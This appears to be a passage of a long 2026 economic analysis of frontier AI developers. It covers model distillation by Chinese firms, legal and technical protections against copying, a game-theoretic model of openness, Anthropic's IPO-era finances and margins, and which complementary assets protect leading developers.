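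The US government has so far responded mostly with warnings. In July, American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions for distillation that amounts to theft. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development. The next day, China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless and said that American companies distil models too and that China would retaliate against any measures,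 according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026).

Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. The Straits Times reports that a US official told Reuters Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Anthropic says Alibaba distilled Claude into its Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models, but Qwen3.7-Max only reached a level that Google had passed six months earlier. Distillation may help Alibaba keep the gap to half a year, but it hasn't been enough to catch up.

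### Can developers stop it?

Anthropic says its newest safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by about 90 to 99 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. But the same article relays a report that DeepSeek and Moonshot then turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The report's sources are anonymous, and nobody has published records that confirm the report.

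Anthropic describes a similar switch by Z.ai. Its staff gave up on Claude Fable and moved to an older Claude model and another American developer's top model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. If several developers sell models of similar quality, a follower can learn from whichever is easiest to copy. One developer's defences then do very little to protect the others, and may protect its own lead only slightly.

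Defences also inconvenience paying customers. In June 2026, Anthropic apologised for a safeguard in Fable 5 that changed some answers without telling users. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that the company promised to show users when it passes a suspicious request to another model. Toner (2026), a policy researcher, told the US Senate that AI companies have to trade off preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access. A developer could probably stop most distillation by checking every customer's identity, but it would lose some customers to rivals that skip the checks.

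### People, papers and stolen weights

Employees know things that a model's answers don't reveal, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a large training run stable. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and its Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 about three years later. OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025.

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has refused since 1872 to enforce most *non-compete agreements*, in which an employee promises not to join a rival. A researcher can therefore resign and start at a competitor the next day. The competitor still doesn't get the former employer's code, data or chips, and one person usually knows only part of the process. Developers can limit how much knowledge they lose by offering high pay, granting shares that employees receive only if they stay, and restricting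 what each employee knows. But Anthropic's history suggests that a group of experienced people with enough money can reach the frontier in a few years.

Even organisations that could never hire such people can read published research. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Leaders have since become more secretive. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, for example, left out the model's size, training data and methods. Readers of a paper also lack the data and practical experience to make a method work at full scale. Still, the shared efficiency gains that Mertens and colleagues measured suggest that know-how spreads fairly quickly, although their estimate can't show how much of those gains came from papers rather than staff moves or independent discovery.

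A rival that stole a model's weights would have the finished model at once. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. The thief would still need chips to run the model and would not learn how to train its successor. Selling the stolen model openly would also be risky. Theft is therefore probably more useful to an intelligence agency or a criminal group than to a company that wants to compete for years.

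Public evidence of such thefts is thin. The best-known loss of weights is a leak in March 2023, when someone posted Meta's first Llama model online about a week after Meta began sharing it with researchers. The scale of distillation is weak evidence that Chinese developers don't have the weights of the leading American models, because a company that had them could generate as many answers as it liked on its own machines, without thousands of fake accounts.

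### How much does the law protect?

Contracts are the most direct legal defence against distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing systems, with some exceptions. They have enforced these terms mainly by closing accounts. IBTimes UK points out that the recent allegations are based on service agreements, not court findings. Contracts bind only those who agree to them, so a developer may have no contract claim against a company that bought transcripts from a reseller.

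Copyright adds little protection against copying, since US law covers only works with a human author, which excludes most of what a model writes. Developers who relied on copyright would also be in an awkward position, because they defend their own training on other people's books and articles as fair use.

Patents have not mattered much either, which fits Teece's doubts about them. Google obtained a US patent on the transformer in 2019. Its rivals all build on that design, but Google does not appear to have sued any of them for infringing the patent.

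Trade-secret law has more force, at least against insiders. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A San Francisco jury convicted him in January 2026. Trade-secret law matters particularly in California because employers there can't stop people from leaving, only from taking files with them.

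Trade-secret law is a less certain defence against distillation, because it allows a company to work out a secret by studying a product obtained honestly. A developer could argue that using fake accounts is dishonest, but even if it won, it would have to enforce the judgment against a company in China. At the Chengdu meeting, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

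### Why would a developer give its weights away?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, though it usually keeps the training data private. A developer gives up less by releasing a model half a year behind the frontier than by releasing a leading one, even if the release greatly increases the number of organisations that hold a dangerous capability.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model to work out when openness is profitable. It has three players: an incumbent developer, a deployer that builds an application on the incumbent's AI model, and a rival developer that arrives in the second of two periods. The incumbent first chooses a high or low fee and how open to be with its weights, documentation and tools. The deployer then decides how much work to put into its application. In the second period, the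 deployer either stays with the incumbent or switches to the rival.

Openness makes the incumbent's model cheaper to adapt, so the deployer uses it more and pays more in fees. But the published material also makes the rival's model cheaper to adapt. Experience has the opposite effect, because a deployer that has used the incumbent's model for a long time knows its quirks, and that knowledge saves money only if it stays. In the second period, an application of quality Q costs:

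- cQ² / ((1 + kQ₁)(1 + η̄)) with the incumbent
- cQ² / ((1 + η₁)(1 + η̄)) with the rival

Here *c* sets the general level of costs and *k* is the strength of learning. Both developers choose the maximum openness, η̄, in the second period, because they face no later competition. They also charge the same low fee by then, so the deployer stays if kQ₁ ≥ η₁. The incumbent therefore has three strategies worth considering:

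- **Harvest:** Charge a high fee, be fully open, and accept that the deployer will leave.
- **Defend:** Charge a high fee, but restrict openness enough to keep the deployer.
- **Dominate:** Charge a low fee, so that the deployer uses the model heavily and learns enough to stay even though the model is fairly open.

The table shows the incumbent's total profit for three values of *k*, calculated using the other values from one of Xu and colleagues' illustrations. The maximum openness is 1.5.

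| Learning (*k*) | Harvest | Defend | Dominate | Openness under the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.8 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 1.50 |
| 0.20 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 7.8 | 8.6 | 9.0 | 1.29 |

The main result is that openness first falls and then rises as learning gets stronger. With weak learning, the incumbent can't keep the deployer at a reasonable cost, so it has no reason to hold anything back. With moderate learning, the deployer is worth keeping and secrecy helps to keep it. With strong learning, experience keeps the deployer with the incumbent even if the incumbent discloses a lot.

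This may help explain why developers release their models so differently. Meta released Llama's weights through 2025, but in 2026 it offered Muse Spark only through its own apps and a programming interface. OpenAI keeps its flagship models closed but publishes the weights of its gpt-oss models. Alibaba publishes many Qwen models and charges customers who want Alibaba to run them. By August 2026, others had published over 150,000 variants of Qwen models. Xu and colleagues caution that choices like these can't prove which strategy a company is following, because differences in capability or marketing could produce the same pattern.

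The result depends most on the assumption that a deployer's experience is useless with another developer's model. When Xu and colleagues assume instead that some of that experience carries over, the incumbent finds it harder to keep the deployer. Some experience probably carries over in practice, since applications such as the programming tool Cursor already combine models from several developers.

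Their model also assumes that the competing AI models are about equally capable and that only the incumbent sells access to the incumbent's model. But once weights are public, any cloud company can host them and undercut the developer's price. Their model therefore probably overstates what a developer can earn from a fully open release.

### How strong is appropriability for frontier models?

Overall, a leading developer has fairly weak protection against copying. It can usually keep rivals from getting its exact model if it keeps the weights on its own servers, but it can't stop them from learning its methods within a year or two, or from using the model's answers to train others that perform nearly as well. Its protection comes mostly from secrecy and technical defences, which become less effective once it sells the model widely.

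How much distillation contributes is the least certain part of this judgement. If Anthropic's and OpenAI's defences hold and Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, distillation was probably important. But the US government announced tighter limits on chip sales to China on 16 November 2026, which could also explain a growing gap. If leaders still can't do much to stop rivals copying their models, their profits will depend mainly on their complementary assets.

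## Who keeps the money that frontier models earn?

Customers probably receive most of the value that frontier models create, because competition turns falling costs into lower prices. Anthropic spends more than half of what its customers pay on computing power. Developers have made little profit so far because they put most of the remaining money into the next model. Founders, staff and early investors have gained a great deal on paper, but those gains depend on future profits.

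### How much do innovators usually keep?

William Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of the value of their innovations in the United States between 1948 and 2001. A Schumpeterian profit is the profit above a normal return on capital that a firm earns by innovating.

Nordhaus could not add up the value of every invention, so he looked at how far productivity growth in American businesses outside farming led to lower prices, and how far it led to higher profits. Suppose a new method halves the cost of making a chair. If rivals copy the method at once, the price halves too and buyers get the whole benefit, but if nobody can copy it, the maker can leave the price unchanged and keep the saving. Nordhaus concluded that innovators kept about 7 per cent of the gain at first, and that this share shrank by about 20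 per cent a year.

A simplified formula shows how these two numbers produce such a small total. If an innovation stays useful forever, the innovator's share of its present value is:

share = α·r / (r + λ)

Here α is the share the innovator keeps at first, λ is the rate at which that share shrinks, and *r* is the discount rate, which makes later benefits count for less. With α = 0.07, λ = 0.20 and *r* = 0.09, the innovator keeps 0.07 × 0.09 / 0.29, or about 2.2 per cent.

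The estimate is an average for a whole economy, and some innovators keep far more. But the formula suggests that a large initial share is worth little if imitation is fast. Suppose an AI developer starts with half of its model's value instead of 7 per cent, but its share halves every six months. Then λ is about 1.39, and the developer ends up with only 3 per cent of that value.

Customers seem to be getting most of the saving as models become cheaper to rebuild. According to figures from Morningstar, an investment research company, the price of processing the same amount of text at the same level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026, or roughly sevenfold a year (TechCentral.ie, *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*). The cost of rebuilding a model falls by a similar factor, about four to eight a year, if training methods become three to six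 times more efficient each year. The comparison is loose because the price also depends on what it costs to run a model.

Customers who always want the newest model save much less. Anthropic charged $10 per million tokens read for Claude Fable 5.1 and charges $8 for Fable 5.2. A low price also doesn't prove that customers benefit. *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), from OnlyCFO, a newsletter for finance managers, expresses doubt that most companies have raised revenue or cut costs enough to justify their current AI spending.

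### Where does Anthropic's revenue go?

Anthropic's accounts show most clearly where customers' money goes. The company filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and added its third-quarter results on 2 November.

| First half of 2026 | Amount | Cents per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.29 billion | 100 |
| Serving customers | $2.38 billion | 15 |
| Partner fees and marketing | about $3.2 billion | 19 |
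| Research and development | about $9.7 billion | 60 |
| Other operating costs | about $1.7 billion | 10 |
| Operating loss | $0.69 billion | 4 |

"Serving customers" is the cost of running Claude for people who pay for it. Partner fees are the cut that cloud platforms take when they resell Claude. Tom's Hardware gives the revenue and serving cost, and estimates that 66 cents of each dollar remained after fees and marketing. The operating loss figure is from The Indian Express (2026).

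OnlyCFO calculates that Anthropic's margin would have been 55.5 per cent if half of its research and development had counted as a cost of serving customers, which implies a research budget of about $9.7 billion. *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives the same figure as the cost of computing and infrastructure for research alone. That description can't be right, because Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing for all purposes, including the $2.38 billion for serving paying customers. The figure is almost certainly the whole research budget, including salaries and other costs.

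The table has no separate line for computing because its costs are spread across several lines. Besides serving and research, they include up to $640 million for free users of Claude, which Anthropic counts as marketing. In total, computing cost 55 cents for each dollar of revenue.

Anthropic keeps 85 cents of each dollar after paying to run its finished models, but it still makes an operating loss because that margin leaves out the cost of developing them. Ordinary software companies also leave development out of this margin, but they can sell a program for years. Anthropic has to replace its models every few months, so training them is more like a running cost. If all research counted as a cost of serving customers, the margin would be about 26 per cent. Subtracting partner fees and marketing as well would reduce it to about 6 per cent.

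The 85 per cent margin also depends on how Anthropic divides its computing costs between research and serving customers. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic uses one shared pool of computing for both and doesn't disclose the split. If $1 billion that it counts as research was actually spent on serving customers, the margin would be 79 per cent.

The quarterly results show how sensitive profits are to the price of computing.

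| 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.73 billion | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Computing, all uses | $3.39 billion | $5.56 billion | $9.86 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating result | –$1.67 billion | +$0.97 billion | –$0.57 billion |
| Net loss | $14.4 billion | $66.3 billion | $23.3 billion |

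The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* gives the revenue and results for the later quarters, and Sacra's *Anthropic* (2026) gives the third-quarter computing bill. The first quarter's operating result, computing bill and net loss are calculated by subtraction from the totals.

Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter but an operating loss in the third. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that the company attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing bought at short notice, which cost much more than capacity under its long-term contracts, and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made about $1.4 billion.

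The expensive computing matters more for how the gains are divided. If Anthropic had still earned $2.08 per dollar of computing, its computing bill would have been about $1.7 billion lower. So when customers want more than a developer can supply, the owners of spare computing can take part of the developer's profit.

### Why did Anthropic report an $80.7 billion loss?

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was almost five times its revenue, but $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge. Muppidi and Hirsch explain in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that Amazon, Google and others had lent the company money through convertible notes, which are debts that later turn into shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the shares it would have to hand over, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss.

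For example, if an investor lends a company $1 billion and the shares it will receive become worth $5 billion, the company records a $4 billion loss without paying anyone. The charge reflects a real effect on the other shareholders, who end up owning a smaller part of the company. But it doesn't show whether selling access to Claude is profitable, and Mowshowitz suggests treating the notes as if they had already become shares.

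Most of the remaining loss also came from financing. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports $10.4 billion in other expenses over nine months, mainly because of how Anthropic accounts for its financing agreements with partners.

Anthropic's finances look better when measured in cash. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that operations brought in $3.93 billion in the first half of the year, while the company spent only $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets. By the end of June, it had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held $131.7 billion, so it cannot have lost $80 billion in cash over those six months.

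### What do other developers earn?

OpenAI's finances looked much worse than Anthropic's in early 2026. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites a report by The Information that OpenAI took in about $5.7 billion in the first quarter and had an operating margin of about –122 per cent, or a loss of roughly $7 billion. Anthropic's margin in the same quarter was –35 per cent.

OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025. These figures come from accounts that the writer Ed Zitron made public and the Financial Times verified, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Close to half of the costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing, so Microsoft received more money from OpenAI than OpenAI received from all its customers.

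Reports of OpenAI's current run rate conflict. Axios reported in late September 2026 that it was near $70 billion. But in October a source told Reuters that OpenAI had told investors the run rate was $50 billion and that it expected $70 billion by the end of the year, according to The Paypers (2026). The lower figure seems more likely for the autumn, because the $70 billion Axios reported may have been the year-end forecast. Both reports rely on anonymous sources, and OpenAI declined to comment.

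On either figure, OpenAI and Anthropic have sales of the same order. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, and Sacra estimates its run rate at the end of October at $80 billion. A direct comparison is risky because Anthropic counts the full price that customers pay through cloud resellers and records the resellers' cut as a cost. A company that counted only its own share would report less revenue from the same sales.

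Smaller developers have similar kinds of costs but much less revenue. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, had revenue of 312 million yuan in 2024 and spent about 2.2 billion yuan on research and development, about seven times its revenue, according to the prospectus for its Hong Kong listing. MiniMax took in $53 million in the first nine months of 2025 and spent $180 million on research, more than three times its revenue. Anthropic spent 60 per cent of its revenue on research in the first half of 2026. The Zhipu and MiniMax figures are old by the industry's standards, but they show why a developer needs large sales as well as a good model.

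### What goes to suppliers, staff and investors?

Cloud providers receive most of what developers spend on computing, but they have to spend much of it on chips and other equipment, which Tully puts at about 80 per cent of the cost of a data centre. Chip makers keep an unusually large part of their revenue as profit. In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia had an operating income of $36.0 billion on revenue of $57.0 billion, a margin of 63 per cent. No frontier developer that publishes accounts has come close to that margin.

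Some cloud providers also own shares in AI developers and resell their models. Amazon and Google sell computing to Anthropic, take a fee when customers buy Claude through their platforms, and each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic's shares, according to The Tech Portal. They can profit even if Anthropic never earns much. But a stake in a developer can also lose its owner money. OpenAI's losses reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion in one quarter of 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*.

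Application companies, which build products on other companies' models, are harder to assess because few publish accounts. They benefit from cheaper models and can choose between suppliers. Cursor, for example, built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, which reduces what it pays Anthropic or OpenAI. However, a model developer can start competing with its customers. Sacra relays a Forbes report that Spellbook, which reviews contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

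Anthropic's staff have gained more from its shares than they could have from its revenue. The company had about 5,300 employees in September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) puts its outstanding stock options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) at 1.77 billion. At the offer price of $83, those shares would be worth $147 billion before subtracting what the holders must pay for them. The seven founders own about 10 per cent of the company, worth about another $150 billion. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion.

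These gains depend on what investors expect. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November. At the offer price, it was worth about $1.5 trillion, including shares it has promised but not yet issued. If that valuation were a correct forecast of its future profits, and Anthropic kept 2.2 per cent of the value it created, its models would have to create about $68 trillion, more than twice what the United States produces in a year. Investors must expect Anthropic to keep a much larger share than innovators usually do, or expect AI to be worth an extraordinary amount, or both.

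Investors' expectations can also change quickly. The Paypers reports that prospective buyers valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October, but at $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances later that month.

### How long does a model earn money?

Over 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue between July and September 2026 came from models it had released within the previous six months. Most customers who stopped using older models probably switched to Anthropic's newer ones. Even so, Anthropic can't rely on one good model for years of revenue. If it had stopped releasing models in March, customers who wanted something better would have had to go elsewhere.

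Price cuts further shorten the time in which a model earns money. In July, OpenAI cut one of its flagship models to a fifth of its previous price. In September, Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20 per cent. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimates that price reductions lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or about 5 per cent of its second-quarter revenue.

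A developer can cut prices and keep its margin if its newer models are also cheaper to run. Anthropic says that a typical task costs customers about 40 per cent less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, because of lower prices and better efficiency, and that it maintained its margins. However, the company gave these figures shortly before it sold shares, and its accounts don't show margins for individual models.

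Anthropic has committed to buying computing for years ahead, but its contracts with customers would not protect it for long if they wanted to leave. About 80 per cent of its revenue depends on how much customers use its models. Many customers can reduce their use or end the contract with little or no notice, as Kahn points out. At the end of September, the company had contracts for $13.8 billion of revenue that it had not yet booked, which is less than 11 weeks of sales at the third quarter's rate.

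Anthropic may also lose some revenue by enforcing its own rules. It estimates that customers who broke its usage policies or commercial terms brought in between 5 and 7 per cent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Those terms restrict distillation, so part of this money may have come from rivals copying Claude. Anthropic keeps earning from such customers while it investigates them, so its financial interest conflicts with its interest in stopping misuse. It expects these customers' share of revenue to fall.

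### Do customers stay?

Anthropic's *net revenue retention* was about 900 per cent in September 2026. This is what a company's customers from a year earlier spend now, divided by what they spent then. Customers who have left count as zero. For every $100 that Anthropic's customers had spent a year earlier, the same group was spending about $900.

This is strong evidence that customers find Claude useful, and very few companies of any kind have grown this way. Anthropic's revenue over twelve months was about 13 times what it was a year earlier. If both figures cover the same periods, existing customers account for roughly 9/13, or 70 per cent, of current revenue, and new customers for the rest.

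But retention measures how much customers' spending has grown, not how hard it would be for them to leave. A company that spends nine times as much on Claude as last year may have increased its spending on OpenAI's models just as fast. A few customers with very large increases can also raise the average, which is why OnlyCFO recommends using medians. Anthropic's five largest customers provided 36 per cent of its revenue in the first quarter and 21 per cent in the third, so it has at least become less dependent on its largest customers.

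The evidence on how readily customers switch between models is mixed. Andrey Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) studies OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can send requests to many models. It finds that new models gain users quickly, then level off within weeks. Some releases take users from competing models, while others mainly attract new demand. Many applications use several models at once. Fradkin concludes that models differ enough for their developers to keep some power over prices, since customers would otherwise all choose the cheapest model of a given quality.

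*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) adds data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and estimates a short-run *price elasticity* just above one, which means that a 10 per cent price cut raises use by slightly more than 10 per cent. At that elasticity, a price cut leaves revenue almost unchanged but increases the computing the developer has to pay for. Over several years, however, customers may find many more uses for cheap models.

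Evidence from OpenRouter probably overstates how easily most customers switch, because people choose OpenRouter in order to switch between models. A large bank that switches has to test the new model, check its security and retrain its staff. The same caution applies to Vercel, which also lets software developers choose between models. Open-weight models processed 13 per cent of the text on Vercel in April 2026 and more than half in August, yet Anthropic still received almost two-thirds of the money. Customers seem to move simple work to cheap models quickly and keep paying Anthropic for difficult work, where using a model that is six months behind matters more.

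Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 per cent in the second quarter and 47 per cent in the third, which may show that a developer's growth slows when its models fall behind competitors' models. Mowshowitz thinks the main reason was that users disliked several Claude Opus releases and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is close to its limit.

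Anthropic bought $5 billion of extra computing because customers wanted more than it could supply, which is hard to reconcile with a general lack of demand. The shortage also counts against Mowshowitz's explanation, but that explanation is still plausible for some customers, because the shortage doesn't show how much more they would have wanted if Claude had been clearly ahead. Price cuts and scarce computing probably slowed growth too. Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which was much better received, in late September, so the fourth-quarter results should help to distinguish between these explanations.

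### How long must a lead last to repay a model?

An invented example shows how the speed of imitation and the loyalty of customers combine. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to develop and earns $300 million in its first month, after serving costs and partner fees. This margin falls by 5 per cent a month as the model ages. Once a rival matches the model, the margin falls by 25 per cent a month instead. If the rival arrives after *T* months, the model earns this much over its lifetime, in millions of dollars:

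300 × (1 − 0.95ᵀ) / 0.05 + 300 × 0.95ᵀ⁻¹ × 0.75 / 0.25

The first half of the formula covers the months before the rival arrives, and the second half covers the months after. For *T* = 4, the model earns $1,113 million before the rival arrives and $772 million afterwards. The table also shows the case where customers are more loyal, so the margin falls by only 15 per cent a month after the rival arrives.

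| Rival arrives after | Monthly fall afterwards | Lifetime margin | Gain or loss | Month in which the model pays for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 25% | $1.88 billion | –$0.12 billion | Never |
| 4 months | 15% | $2.57 billion | +$0.57 billion | 10th |
| 12 months | 25% | $3.27 billion | +$1.27 billion | 8th |
| 12 months | 15% | $3.72 billion | +$1.72 billion | 8th |

With the less loyal customers, the developer needs a lead of about five months to recover the model's cost. A lead of six to seven months, about how far behind the best Chinese models were in late 2026, would earn it a profit of roughly $300 million to $500 million. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google often overtake one another within weeks. If a rival matched the model after two months, the developer would earn only $1.4 billion from it and fail to recover almost a third of its cost.

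The example leaves out market growth, which has been fast enough to hide many mistakes. It also leaves out what the developer learns for its next model, so a model that loses money on its own may still be worth training. And if AI makes research much cheaper, as Anthropic hopes, developers will have less to recover from each model. But market growth may slow while the next model costs more than $2 billion.

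Even so, the table suggests that a developer can make up for a short lead by keeping its customers. After a four-month lead, loyal customers are worth an extra $690 million, about as much as the developer would gain by staying ahead for another three or four months.

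## Do chips, cloud capacity, customers and distribution protect the leaders?

Chips, cloud capacity, customers and distribution protect the leading developers from newcomers much better than from one another. Anthropic rents most of its computing from other companies, and several of its suppliers also sell competing models. Chips and data centres are the hardest of these assets to get, and their owners can earn money from whichever developer is ahead.

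### Why might the market stay concentrated if knowledge leaks?

Azoulay and colleagues argued in 2024 that a leading developer's knowledge would eventually reach its rivals, but that newcomers would still need expensive assets that large technology companies control. They expected that a few incumbents would probably supply the models while start-ups built applications on top of them, much as app makers depend on Apple's and Google's phone systems.

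They list six such assets: computing power for training, the capacity to run a finished model for users, safety procedures, benchmarks, private training data and *data network effects*. In a data network effect, people's use of a model produces data that improves it, and the better model attracts more users.

Part of their evidence comes from the leak of Meta's Llama model in 2023. By the end of that year, 30 per cent of new language models from start-ups and academic groups were built on Llama or its direct descendants. Yet customers kept adopting the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so free access to a good model evidently did not replace everything else those companies offered.

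Two of their 2024 premises have held up well: knowledge spreads, and training has kept getting more expensive. To illustrate the scale required, they cited Meta's plan to acquire 350,000 Nvidia chips, worth about $10 billion. Anthropic spent almost that much on computing between July and September 2026 alone.

They were less successful at predicting who would lead. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, point out that Google was the obvious candidate in 2017, because it had invented the transformer and had plenty of money and data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it anyway. Azoulay and colleagues did think new companies might end up controlling a concentrated market.

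They also hoped that a "rogue" technology giant, probably Meta, would keep the market open by giving its models away. But Meta kept its Muse Spark model closed in 2026, and Chinese developers became the main source of strong open-weight models. Benchmarks have also done little to protect the leaders, because outside institutes such as Epoch AI and CAISI now run many of the important tests.

### Which assets can a rival rent?

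An asset protects a developer only if rivals can't easily get it, and it protects the developer's profits only if the developer owns it or can rent it cheaply.

| Asset | Is it scarce? | Can a rival rent or buy it? | Who controls it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Yes | Yes, but often years ahead | Chip makers and cloud companies |
| Capital | For most companies | Yes, if investors expect fast growth | Investors and suppliers |
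| Distribution | Partly | Yes, for a fee | Mostly Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and Meta |
| Usage data | Partly | Partly, and substitutes exist | Developers and their customers |
| Integration into customers' work | It takes time to build | No | Developers and their customers |

**Chips and data centres.** Anthropic told investors that demand for advanced AI would probably exceed supply and be "limited principally by the availability of compute", according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026). Data centres also need electricity and grid connections, which can take years to arrange.

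Anthropic reduces its dependence on any one supplier by using four kinds of chips: Amazon's Trainium, Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), and graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) describes the software Anthropic wrote to spread work across them. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, the company also plans to lease chips itself and have partners provide only the buildings, power and day-to-day operation. A smaller company would find it harder to use several kinds of chips, because it would have to write and maintain similar software with far fewer engineers.

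Capital seems to be necessary for building a leading model, but not sufficient. Companies that investors already believe in can raise very large sums. In the week Anthropic published its prospectus, Meta was seeking up to $95 billion, according to Hindustan Times. But Meta and Apple both have plenty of money, and neither has a leading model. Capital protects Anthropic from a start-up that can't raise $10 billion, but not from Google.

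**Distribution.** Companies that own popular products can offer a model to users who weren't looking for one. Google can build Gemini into its Chrome browser, and Microsoft can build a model into Office. Azoulay and colleagues add that such companies can make their preferred model the default and use a person's location or browsing history to improve its answers.

Anthropic has to pay other companies for much of its distribution. Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud marketplaces brought in about $7.8 billion in the first half of 2026, which was 48 per cent of its revenue, up from 11 per cent in 2023. The fees Anthropic paid to partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. If all of that increase went to the three cloud companies, they kept about 35 cents of each dollar that customers spent on Claude through their marketplaces. Other partners also received fees, so the true share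 is probably somewhat lower, though still high.

Companies that control distribution also need good models. Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to offer Claude to users of its Copilot assistant, although it held a stake of about $135 billion in OpenAI, according to tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez*. Apple similarly agreed to use Gemini. A developer with an excellent model can therefore usually find a distributor, though it may have to give up much of the revenue.

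**Usage data.** Goldstein and Salib argue that data from users no longer drives progress. Until late 2024, developers improved their models mainly by training them on more human-written text. Now they rely heavily on *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems in a virtual environment and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. A developer needs skilled engineers to build these environments, but not millions of users.

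Recent history suggests that usage data doesn't produce a strong network effect. If it did, OpenAI's lead should have grown, because ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users in February 2026, far more than Claude. Yet Anthropic's models took first place in several rankings later that year. Much of the most valuable data also can't be used for training, since Anthropic's standard commercial terms don't allow it to train on business customers' material.

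Still, usage data may matter more for long office tasks than for mathematics or programming. A computer can easily check whether a program runs, but not whether a legal memo was useful to the client. Developers that see their models fail at many such office tasks could learn which training environments to build next.

**Integration into customers' work.** Customers that have built Claude into their work find it hard to switch. No rival can rent this advantage, so of the assets listed, it most clearly belongs to the developer. But customers often use several models at once, and most of Anthropic's can leave at short notice. Kahn reports that the company now offers discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, which suggests Anthropic doesn't expect integration alone to keep them.

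### Why do Anthropic's suppliers also compete with it?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing power, resell Claude and offer competing models. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $15 billion more, while Google has invested about $23 billion and promised another $20 billion. Both promises are conditional. Microsoft is a smaller shareholder. In 2025 it agreed to invest up to $5 billion, and Anthropic agreed at the same time to buy $30 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft.

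Google, for example, has mixed incentives. If a customer picks Gemini, Google keeps all the revenue. If the customer buys Claude through Google's cloud, Google still collects a fee, probably sells Anthropic some of the computing, and benefits as a part-owner of Anthropic. Google would rather sell Gemini, but it has little reason to drive Claude out of the market.

Even so, Anthropic warns investors that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms and could favour their own models. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, argues more broadly that technology giants can use their control of computing, data, models and distribution to decide which companies succeed. So far there is little public evidence that the three cloud companies have used this power against Anthropic, and any that did would lose a very large customer to the other two.

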